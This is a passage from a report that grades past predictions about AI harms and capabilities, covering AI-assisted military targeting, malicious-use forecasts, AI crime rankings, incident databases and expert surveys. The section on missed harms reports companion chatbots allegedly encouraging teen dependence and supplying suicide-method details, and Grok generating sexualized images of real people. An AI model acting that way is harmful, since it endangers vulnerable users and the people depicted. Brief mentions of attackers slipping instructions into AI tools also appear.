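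*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes one of the strikes. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike was not public until 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson revealed it in a book.

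Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim in the 2015 letter that AI could make battlefields safer "for humans, especially civilians". But the analysis doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, and the number of strikes grew. The military also keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders can't compare them with the rest.

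The best-known reports of such software come from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a target, according to the report. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

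These systems aren't autonomous weapons, because a person approves each attack. But a person who takes 20 seconds to approve an attack adds little to the machine's choice. The 2015 signatories asked for "meaningful human control", which is stricter than requiring a human to be present, but they forecast machines that needed no approval. In 2026 Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, objected to using language models to generate and rank targets. They argued that the systems' speed and scale may make it impossible to respect the laws of war properly, even without errors.

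### The treaty talks

Campaigners have sought a ban mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member countries. The members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In December 2021, the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel opposed binding limits, so the members agreed only to keep talking. The American representative called this "a dream mandate" because it excluded no outcome.

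The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with a similar result, falling short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported binding rules or were open to them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

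*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by an advocate of a treaty, describes how the draft changed during the final night. At about 2 a.m. it still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the references to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. A group of government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss chairman defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

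Russia argues that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and some legal scholars argue that whoever launches such a weapon remains responsible for what it does. Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He writes that the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone chose "a target category, not a victim", so it is hard to say who intended the three deaths.

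Countries that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for land mines and cluster munitions, but it would bind only those that joined. Robert Trager, a political scientist who attended the 2021 talks, thought a ban would also be difficult because autonomous weapons had barely been used, whereas governments knew what mines and cluster bombs could do when they gave them up.

### Grades

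| Claim | Timing | Scale | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter: deployment feasible "within years, not decades" | 2020 to 2024, on disputed evidence | The claim needs only one working system | Happened in time |
| 2015 letter: a global arms race | Under way by 2026 | Several major powers | Happened in time |
| 2015 letter: cheap and ubiquitous weapons | Cheap components by 2026 | Tests and select uses | Happened in a smaller or different form |
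| 2015 letter: black markets and terrorists | Not by December 2026 | No documented case | Did not happen |
| 2015 letter: assassination, repression and ethnic killing | Not by December 2026 | No documented case | Did not happen |
| Walsh, 2017: machines that can't comply with the laws of war make lethal decisions "in the short term" | Due in 2022, documented in 2026 | Three civilian deaths | Happened late |
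| 2017 letter: war on a greater scale than ever and too fast for people to follow | Not by December 2026 | Groups of six to ten drones | Did not happen |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017: swarms of tiny drones kill politicians and students | Not by December 2026 | No documented case | Did not happen |

The first grade depends on accepting the account from either Libya or Bakhmut. A reader who rejects both would have to choose "happened late", because the remaining case, Zaporizhzhia, came a year after the deadline. That reader might still accept that eleven years is closer to "years" than to "decades".

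The signatories could fairly object to the grade "did not happen" for their prediction that autonomous weapons would reach black markets and terrorists. They wrote that this was only a matter of time, and the December 2026 deadline comes from the grading rule. A cheap civilian computer has already reached Russian weapons makers through resellers despite export controls, and terrorists could buy the same part. So far, autonomous weapons have caused about five known deaths, two of them according to a manufacturer, in a war that has killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians by other means.

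## Which other AI harms were predicted, and which were missed?

Election deepfakes, job losses and autonomous weapons got most of the attention between 2015 and 2020, but some groups tried to list the harms of AI more broadly. Three of these attempts are detailed enough to grade: a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, OpenAI's 2019 warnings about its language model GPT-2, and a 2020 ranking of future crimes. An accurate list can still leave out many harms, so we should also check whether anyone had predicted the harms that did happen.

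### Malicious use, five years ahead

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented their conclusions a year later. Its 26 authors included Rebecca Crootof, who bet on a deepfake scandal later that year, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. They considered only technologies that existed, at least as demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, so the deadline for their predictions was February 2023.

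*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presented its scenarios as illustrations and said some might never happen, so most of them are warnings rather than predictions. It was firmer about the general direction, predicting that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

Much of the argument rested on attackers' trade-off between quantity and quality. Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software. A message tailored to its victim works better than a generic one, but someone has to research the victim and write it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker can write 2,000 tailored messages a year and 10% succeed, giving 200 victims. A million generic messages, of which one in 10,000 succeeds, would give 100 victims but take only an afternoon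 to send. If software could tailor a million messages and 1% succeeded, there would be 10,000 victims.

In early 2018 the evidence for AI-enabled attacks came from security researchers' experiments, such as a program that wrote tweets to match each target's interests. In an earlier survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used it. They also noted that investigators often can't tell whether AI, a person or a simple script was behind an attack. This still makes the digital scenarios hard to grade.

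By the deadline, when ChatGPT was less than three months old, the public record contained little beyond a few frauds that used cloned voices. The evidence became much stronger afterward. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites reports from Microsoft and OpenAI that state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing and similar deceptions. In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its programming assistant, Claude Code (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, TIME).

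*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 leading models could find large numbers of previously unknown software flaws on their own. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which recorded an 89% rise in one year in attacks by adversaries who use AI. That figure would rise even if existing hackers adopted AI without attacking more often. CrowdStrike also found that attackers slipped malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organizations during 2025. Brundage and colleagues had expected attacks on AI systems, though their main example was corrupted training data.

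"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) tentatively suggested that chatbots might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". This came true almost exactly in a case reported in February 2024, when a finance employee transferred $25 million after a video meeting in which the colleagues on the screen were deepfakes.

Nothing in this record comes close to the most dramatic digital scenario in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which criminals use AI to keep finding new software flaws for ransomware called WannaLaugh to exploit. The ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data.

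Most of the physical scenarios have not happened. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in an ordinary cleaning robot, which joins the robots at a ministry in Berlin, recognizes the finance minister and explodes. No terrorists are known to have used a service robot or driverless car in this way, and autonomous drones have killed only a handful of people, all in war. Brundage and colleagues noted that robotics was advancing more slowly than other parts of AI, but they expected attackers to gain an advantage over defenders in the near term.

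Their political scenarios began with state surveillance, which they said was already happening in a limited form. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom Moscow police had traced with face recognition after he protested alone and peacefully in 2019. Fake videos of leaders also appeared before the deadline. In March 2022 a crude deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, but few people believed it.

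| Scenario from 2018 | Grade at February 2023 | Grade at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tailors phishing and impersonates people | Happened in a smaller or different form | Happened late |
| AI finds software flaws and automates hacking | Did not happen | Happened late |
| Attackers trick or corrupt other people's AI systems | Happened in a smaller or different form | Happened late |
| Terrorists turn commercial robots or driverless cars into weapons | Did not happen | Did not happen |
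| Autonomous drones attack in swarms | Did not happen | Happened in a smaller or different form |
| States use AI surveillance against dissent | Happened in time | Happened in time |
| Realistic fake videos of political leaders circulate | Happened in a smaller or different form | Happened late |
| Personalized disinformation sways voters in swing districts | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |

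In early 2023, a reader could reasonably have called the report's cybercrime predictions alarmist, but three years later they looked prescient. The grade for hacking in 2023 is the least certain, because a skilled group could have used AI without leaving any sign of it.

### GPT-2 and machine-written text

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the larger versions in May, August and November. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 124 million in the smallest.

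During those nine months, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and intelligence officials. The staff divided potential abusers into three categories: people with few skills, moderately skilled programmers, and well-funded groups such as state hackers.

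The researchers found some forum users discussing GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but saw no code or documentation suggesting that anyone was building such a tool. Most of those who discussed misuse understood little about machine learning. The researchers attributed the discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to press coverage of the announcement, which means that OpenAI's own warning had prompted some of the interest in misuse that the company was looking for.

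This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, who plan in public, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it provides little information about state hackers, who don't. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

The same researchers made a better prediction in passing. They thought GPT-2 still needed close human supervision to produce convincing messages, and that this gave someone a reason to build an easy public interface for producing text in bulk. They called such an interface "a substantial threat" but would not guess when it would arrive. OpenAI opened a commercial interface to GPT-3, the next model in the series, in June 2020, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

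AI-written spam is now common. Barracuda, an email security company, estimated in June 2025 that AI had written about half of the spam it detected that April. The exact share is doubtful because the estimate relies on software that guesses whether a machine wrote a message, but the company saw a steep rise after ChatGPT appeared. Criminals also use chatbots to write scripts for investment frauds in which they first befriend the victim, according to *AI crime* (Maras, 2026), an article for the UN's crime research institute.

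Propaganda is a more complicated case. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and comments. It concluded that none of them had gained a meaningfully larger audience from using the models. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the conclusion fits with the evidence that election deepfakes were harder to distribute than to produce.

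OpenAI's statement gets the grade "did not happen" as a warning about GPT-2 itself, at least on the evidence to November 2019. As a warning about language models in general, it gets "happened in time" for deceptive email, because OpenAI gave no date and the deadline is therefore December 2026. The fairest grade for fake news is "happened in a smaller or different form". Much of the ridicule and praise OpenAI received in 2019 depended on which warning people thought it was giving.

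Other developers copied the staged release, with mixed results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how, in 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

### Ranking future crimes

News of GPT-2 broke during a two-day workshop on AI and crime at University College London (UCL). The 31 participants came from universities, companies, police forces and government, and most worked in Britain. They imagined crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years and ranked them. The results appeared in the journal Crime Science in August 2020. The article gives the total as 18 kinds of crime but describes 20, the number also given in UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

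Working in small groups, the participants rated each crime on four scales: how much harm it would do, how far it would achieve the criminal's aim (which the organizers called profit), how easy it would be to carry out, and how hard it would be to stop. For each scale they placed sticky notes on a grid with room for only one crime at each extreme and four in the middle. The grid forced them to pick out the best and worst cases without arguing over the exact order of the rest. The organizers averaged the groups' ratings, put the four scales on a common footing, and combined them:

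severity = the smaller of (ease + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how much it matters. Severity is the smaller of the two, so a crime must score high on both to rank high. For example, suppose a crime scores 1.5 for ease and 1 for difficulty of stopping, but 0.5 for harm and −1 for profit. The sums are 2.5 and −0.5, so its severity is −0.5, and would stay the same even if new software made the crime twice as easy.

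Audio and video impersonation ranked first, with high ratings on all four scales. The participants imagined criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, as well as fake videos of public figures. The top group also included driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. AI-driven cyberattacks were only in the middle group. Forged art, AI-assisted stalking, and small burglar robots that enter through a letterbox ranked near the bottom.

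The FBI's figures for 2025 allow a partial comparison. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, made up $30 million.

These sums are large but still a small part of online crime. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4%, of the roughly $20.9 billion in losses recorded by the center, known as IC3. They made up about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud and 1% of the $3 billion lost to business email compromise. Older people do not seem to be especially vulnerable to the AI versions. AARP, an American organization for older people, reports that those aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the $893 million, or 39%,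 compared with 37% of losses from online crime in general.

The FBI can count AI only when a victim mentions it. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and there is some evidence for that. Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 14% of the business email compromise messages it detected in April 2025, far above the 1% of losses in the FBI's figures, although messages and dollars are different measures. But victims can also blame AI wrongly. A stranger sobbing on a bad phone line can sound like a grandchild without any software, and Maras says only that victims "claimed" to have heard a relative's voice.

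On this evidence, the participants were right to put impersonation first and phishing near the top, but they should have ranked cyberattacks higher. Driverless vehicles look badly overrated so far, but the 15-year period runs until 2034, so any crime that has not yet appeared is graded "cannot be judged". The FBI's table can't test the whole order because it ranks crimes by money lost, and fake news and stalking rarely lead to a financial complaint.

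Maras gives a more general reason for caution. Countries have no shared definition of AI crime and no standard way of recording it, so most information about it comes from court cases, press releases and news reports. The problem dates back to at least 2019, when the literature review *Artificial Intelligence Crime* described research on the subject as "still in its infancy".

### Four harms that did occur

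Sexual deepfakes already existed by 2018. Brundage and colleagues mentioned them as "an early sign" that people would stop trusting video, but did not discuss how the videos affected the women in them. None of the UCL categories was devoted to sexual deepfakes. Danielle Citron's 2019 statement to Congress did focus on the victims. In December 2020, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy's *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* listed pornographic deepfakes and "undressing" software as harms already under way, with children apparently among the victims, and added that some targets had reported thinking about suicide.

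The warnings were therefore available, but they took up little space in the general lists. The harm has since grown much larger. In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let users sexualize photographs of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Police from 19 countries had also cooperated in 2025 against an online platform for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and arrested many people.

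Voice-clone fraud is the clearest successful prediction among these cases. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that speech synthesis could be used for impersonation. A year later, a criminal used a clone of a chief executive's voice to defraud a British company of about $243,000. The UCL participants ranked this kind of crime at the top, and their example of an impostor posing as somebody's child resembles the "family in distress" calls that now appear in the FBI's figures.

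People who studied policing warned about wrongful arrests after face recognition, but people who studied malicious use mostly did not. In 2016, Georgetown Law researchers warned in *The Perpetual Line-Up* that police face recognition made mistakes, probably more often with African Americans. Aliman and colleagues also listed misidentification as an existing harm. The UCL ranking included "tricking face recognition", but this referred to criminals fooling the software, not police acting on its mistakes.

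The 2018 report comes closest to predicting this harm in its surveillance story, where a police officer tells a man whom a program has flagged as a threat, "You can't argue with 99.9% accuracy." The man has good reason to argue, because a program that wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 would flag about 10,000 innocent people in a city of 10 million, where there may be only a few real suspects. Searching a large database of faces has the same weakness, since even a low error rate can turn up a stranger who closely resembles the suspect.

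Hoffmann found at least 11 wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. That number is small compared with the counts for fraud, but in each case police detained an innocent person. The total includes only cases in which someone discovered the role of face recognition and a journalist wrote about it.

The lists are weakest on chatbots linked to self-harm and delusions. Williams and Scurrell describe a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming dependent on an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Families suing over such deaths allege that chatbots encouraged dependence, discouraged teenagers from seeking help and gave them details of suicide methods. Other reports describe users developing delusions during long conversations, which the press calls "ChatGPT psychosis".

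Establishing whether the chatbots caused these deaths and delusions is harder than identifying who cloned a voice. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey that Williams and Scurrell cite, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. With use that common, many teenagers who harm themselves will have talked to one, even if it made no difference. Conversation records are better evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote to someone in distress.

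None of the three lists includes this harm. Brundage and colleagues anticipated part of the mechanism when they wrote that convincing chatbots might win people's trust through longer dialogues, but they imagined criminals using the chatbots to get something from victims. Aliman and colleagues came closer in 2020 when they listed persuasive technology and the effects of social media on young people's mental health, though they were writing about feeds and social pressure, not chatbots. Earlier warnings about emotional dependence on machines may well exist outside the literature on AI risk.

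| Harm | Named by 2020? | Place in the three lists |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes, as a harm already under way | A passing mention in 2018 |
| Voice-clone fraud | Yes | In the 2018 report, and part of the top crime in the UCL ranking |
| Wrongful arrest after face recognition | Yes, by researchers on policing | Absent, apart from a line in a story |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm and delusions | Only related harms, in the works discussed here | Absent |

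### Counting incidents

Incident databases seem to offer an alternative to these lists, because they start from what happened. The AI Incident Database began in November 2020 and had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Volunteers submit news stories, and editors combine stories about the same event into one entry. Williams and Scurrell cite yearly totals from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of more than 50% each year.

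Booth reported how the mix had changed, using a tool from researchers at MIT FutureTech that has a language model sort the entries by type of harm. The article gives relative changes, without a count for each type:

| Type of incident | Change |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, especially scams and disinformation | Up eightfold since 2022, the fastest growth of any type |
| Problems between people and chatbots, including delusions | Up in 2025 |
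| AI-generated misinformation | Down in 2025 |
| Discrimination | Down in 2025 |
| Deepfake video | More since 2023 than self-driving vehicles, face recognition and content moderation combined |

This table counts reported incidents, so it doesn't show how common each harm has become. If AI harmed 1,000 people in each of two years, and journalists reported 5% of the cases in the first year and 10% in the second, the database would show a doubling, from 50 to 100, with no change in the number of people harmed. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

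News coverage also shifts between types of harm. The tenth story about a biased hiring program is less newsworthy than the first about a chatbot and a delusion, so the database could show fewer cases of discrimination even as discrimination grew. Hoffmann expects the database to contain too many attention-grabbing incidents and too few in which a system works as intended but does damage because it is used in the wrong place. The sorting tool adds uncertainty because its developers have not fully validated it.

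Counting entries is also a poor way to measure harm, because one entry may describe a single arrest while another covers a program that affected thousands of people. COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, has one entry in the database, the same as a prank video. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS and found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The analysis covered more than 18,000 people, and Hoffmann thinks the software probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions.

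Some harms build up gradually and never become incidents, such as when students rely on AI and learn less, or when people see less of their friends because they talk to an AI companion. New legal duties to report incidents will fill few of these gaps in incident records, because they apply only to the most serious cases.

The counts are still useful for some purposes. A single well-documented entry proves that a harm has occurred, which is all that several of the grades above require. Journalists' habits alone are also unlikely to explain a large change in one category, such as the eightfold rise in malicious use, particularly when separate data from the FBI and security companies also show growth.

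### Harms that nobody listed

A score based on predictions counts only the harms that someone predicted. If a list names 10 harms and 8 of them happen, 80% of its predictions are right. But if 40 kinds of harm happen in the same period, the list covers only 20% of them. The Brier score has the same limitation, since it leaves out events that nobody forecast. A forecaster could even give a 99% chance to "AI will cause some harm not on this list" and receive an almost perfect score of 0.0001 without helping anyone prepare.

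Coverage is harder to measure than accuracy because no complete list of AI harms exists and the result depends on how finely one divides them. For example, Brundage and colleagues predicted that fraudsters would use chatbots to manipulate people, but not that a companion chatbot would encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Whether they missed a harm depends on whether these count as two harms or as one, "manipulation by chatbots".

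*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* missed some harms because it deliberately excluded accidents and indirect effects such as unemployment, which it described as important but needing separate study. The UCL participants were likewise limited to crimes. A chatbot that harms its own user has no attacker, so it fell outside both exercises, and a reader who treated either one as a survey of AI risk would have missed this kind of harm.

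The UCL ranking was also biased toward harms that affect many people at once. Its participants rated AI-assisted stalking low for harm because each case involves one victim, although the organizers stressed that such crimes can be extremely damaging. Sexual deepfakes show the weakness in that reasoning, because each image injures a particular person, but software can cause this harm on a large scale by making thousands of images in an hour.

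In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined 35 of the resulting papers. It found that researchers often took "harm" to mean damage to a company or a mass disaster, and overlooked harm to individuals. Some thought that theoretical work was exempt, and others passed the responsibility to engineers or users. The sample was small, but these researchers had the technical knowledge to foresee misuse.

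Boyarskaya and colleagues recommended asking people whom a system might affect, including those who never use it. For example, a woman whose photographs are online could have explained the danger of an "undressing" program to its developers. Aliman and colleagues proposed taking harms that have already occurred and imagining how each could have turned out worse. They reasoned from the pornographic deepfakes of 2020 that fakes could drive victims to suicide or provoke mobs to attack them. They also warned that records of past harms reveal only past patterns, and that people could still invent threats with no precedent.

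## How accurate were forecasts of what AI would be able to do?

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do are easier to score than predictions of harm, because a judge doesn't have to find out who used a program or what damage it did. The judge must still decide, for example, whether the program writes a good essay.

The most useful record began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They contacted 1,634 researchers, received 352 replies, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

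### How the 2016 survey worked

The questionnaire covered 32 milestones, most of them narrow and concrete. One was folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Another was a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets. Each milestone went to a random group of at least 24 respondents.

A milestone counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. Respondents therefore didn't have to predict which milestones labs would think worth pursuing, but grading their answers requires guessing what labs could have done.

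Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Others gave probabilities for fixed periods, such as the next 10 or 20 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year to get the group's forecast. The dates that journalists quoted are the years in which the average curve reached 50%, such as 2024 for translating languages, 2027 for driving a truck and 2049 for writing a bestseller.

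The two ways of asking often produced different forecasts, though they should have produced the same ones. Respondents who named a year thought AI had an even chance of composing a top-40 song within 10 years. Those who gave a probability for that period put the chance at 27.5%.

### The score in 2023

In February 2023, Patrick Levermore (2023) of the research organization Rethink Priorities graded all 32 milestones, using only the answers that named years. Because the survey's definition of "feasible" gave a lab a year to do the work, he checked which milestones respondents had expected to become feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

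The researchers had given eight milestones at least an even chance of being feasible by then, and AI had reached four of them: winning at poker, sorting long lists of numbers, grouping unfamiliar objects and answering simple factual questions. It had also reached six that they had thought less likely than not. The total was ten, compared with the roughly nine that Levermore estimated the forecasts implied.

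The total was close to the forecast, but some milestones were overdue and others came early. The four overdue milestones were folding laundry, beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. The six early ones were writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, making video from a new angle, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly than expected in games and robotics.

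The forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.21. Levermore rounded probabilities down, so a milestone given a probability between 10% and 50% counted as 10%. Each of the six early milestones therefore added 0.81 to the total before averaging, and together they account for about 71% of the experts' error. A finer reading of the curves would have improved the experts' score.

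The experts scored 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. But someone who had known in 2016 that AI would reach ten of the 32 milestones, but not which ten, could have matched the experts by giving each a 31% chance. Nobody knew that, so the experts deserve credit for judging the overall pace. They also had some idea of the order in which AI would reach the milestones. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, though the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. He found that the score would also have been worse if the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

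With so few milestones, individual judgments affect the score. In the forum version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore notes that changing his mind about two milestones raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Readers challenged his ruling that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades. One sent a ChatGPT essay to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9. If AI had already met that milestone, the experts' score would rise to about 0.24, because they would have underestimated one more advance in language.

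### Milestones since then

Later the same year, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the list again in *Through a Glass Darkly* and gave AI credit for the essay. He called the experts "exactly right" because they had expected it in 2023. That date comes from the respondents who named years. The combined forecast that Grace and colleagues published was 2026, so by that measure AI wrote the essay three years early.

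The table uses the combined forecasts and, for the milestones up to 2023, Alexander's grades.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | Early 2020 | 2019 | Under a year too late |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2021 | About 3 years too late |
| Transcribe speech | 2024 | 2022 | About 2 years too late |
| Write a high-school essay | 2026 | 2023 | About 3 years too late |
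| Outrun people over 5 km | 2028 | 2026 | About 2 years too late |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 | About 24 years too late |
| Beat people at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1 year too early |

The largest error was about the Putnam competition, a six-hour mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 questions, compared with 90 for the best human, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research just released Nomos 1*. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's system solved all 12 problems on the next exam, in December 2025. It solved only eight within the time limit, which would have earned 80 points. The best student scored 110 and the median student 2, according to MAA's *Results of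 the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The 2016 wording set no time limit, but a judge who required one would want a later example.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks. A second Chinese company announced a perfect score that month, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

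The survey's respondents expected research mathematics to take even longer, with an even chance of AI routinely proving theorems worthy of the top journals by about 2060. In June 2026 the best model could solve six or seven of ten research-level test problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). *How OpenAI Beat Math* (Palazzolo) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions that October. The milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, and solving a stated problem doesn't show that it can. But AI reached the harder-sounding half of the milestone, proving them, more than 30 years ahead of the forecast.

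Levermore's remark that robotics was running late no longer applies to every kind of robot. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, recalls that 21 robots took part in Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in 2025, and only six finished. The finishers all needed more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide most of the robots throughout, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). In April 2026 a robot made by Honor completed the course in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, navigating by itself. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning'…* (2026). At its average pace, the robot would cover 5 kilometers in just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run that distance.

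The researchers had expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones by mid-2026. Alexander judged that it had reached nine of those 20 by 2023. Whether AI has reached some of the other 11 will always be arguable. For example, one required a telephone banking system to match human operators "without annoying customers more than humans". But the forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds were too early, whatever AI has achieved since 2023.

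### Asking again in 2019 and 2022

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the survey in late 2019 and early 2020 with 296 researchers. They replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", which is easier to check but harder for AI to satisfy. Even so, the new respondents gave earlier dates than the previous ones for 13 of the 18 milestones that the two surveys shared, and they expected AI to write a bestselling novel almost 25 years sooner.

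The 2019 forecasts implied that AI would have reached only 1.65 of these milestones by January 2022, with a range of 0 to 4. Zhang and colleagues counted one, beating human scores on Atari games, which a DeepMind program did in March 2020. About six months earlier, the respondents had given this an even chance of happening by 2024.

The forecast for the same milestone depends on the statistical method. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves from the 2016 answers on Atari and got a date of early 2025. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the curves' parameters instead and got late 2033. The forecast was therefore five years too late by the first method and more than thirteen years too late by the second. But Levermore and Alexander both judged in 2023 that AI had still not met the milestone, in which case the forecast was not too late.

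A repeat of the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 produced much less accurate forecasts. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than the new respondents expected and none came later. AI had already reached several of the nine when the survey took place. For example, the researchers predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, but a program had done so in 2019. That question might have confused people who assumed that nobody would ask about a past event, but ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that AI had not yet reached, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

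Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the date. If AI solves a problem in 2023, a forecast of "six years" is off by one year when made in 2016 and by five when made in 2022. The median date moved by three years between the surveys. It would have moved by six if the researchers had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept their original dates.

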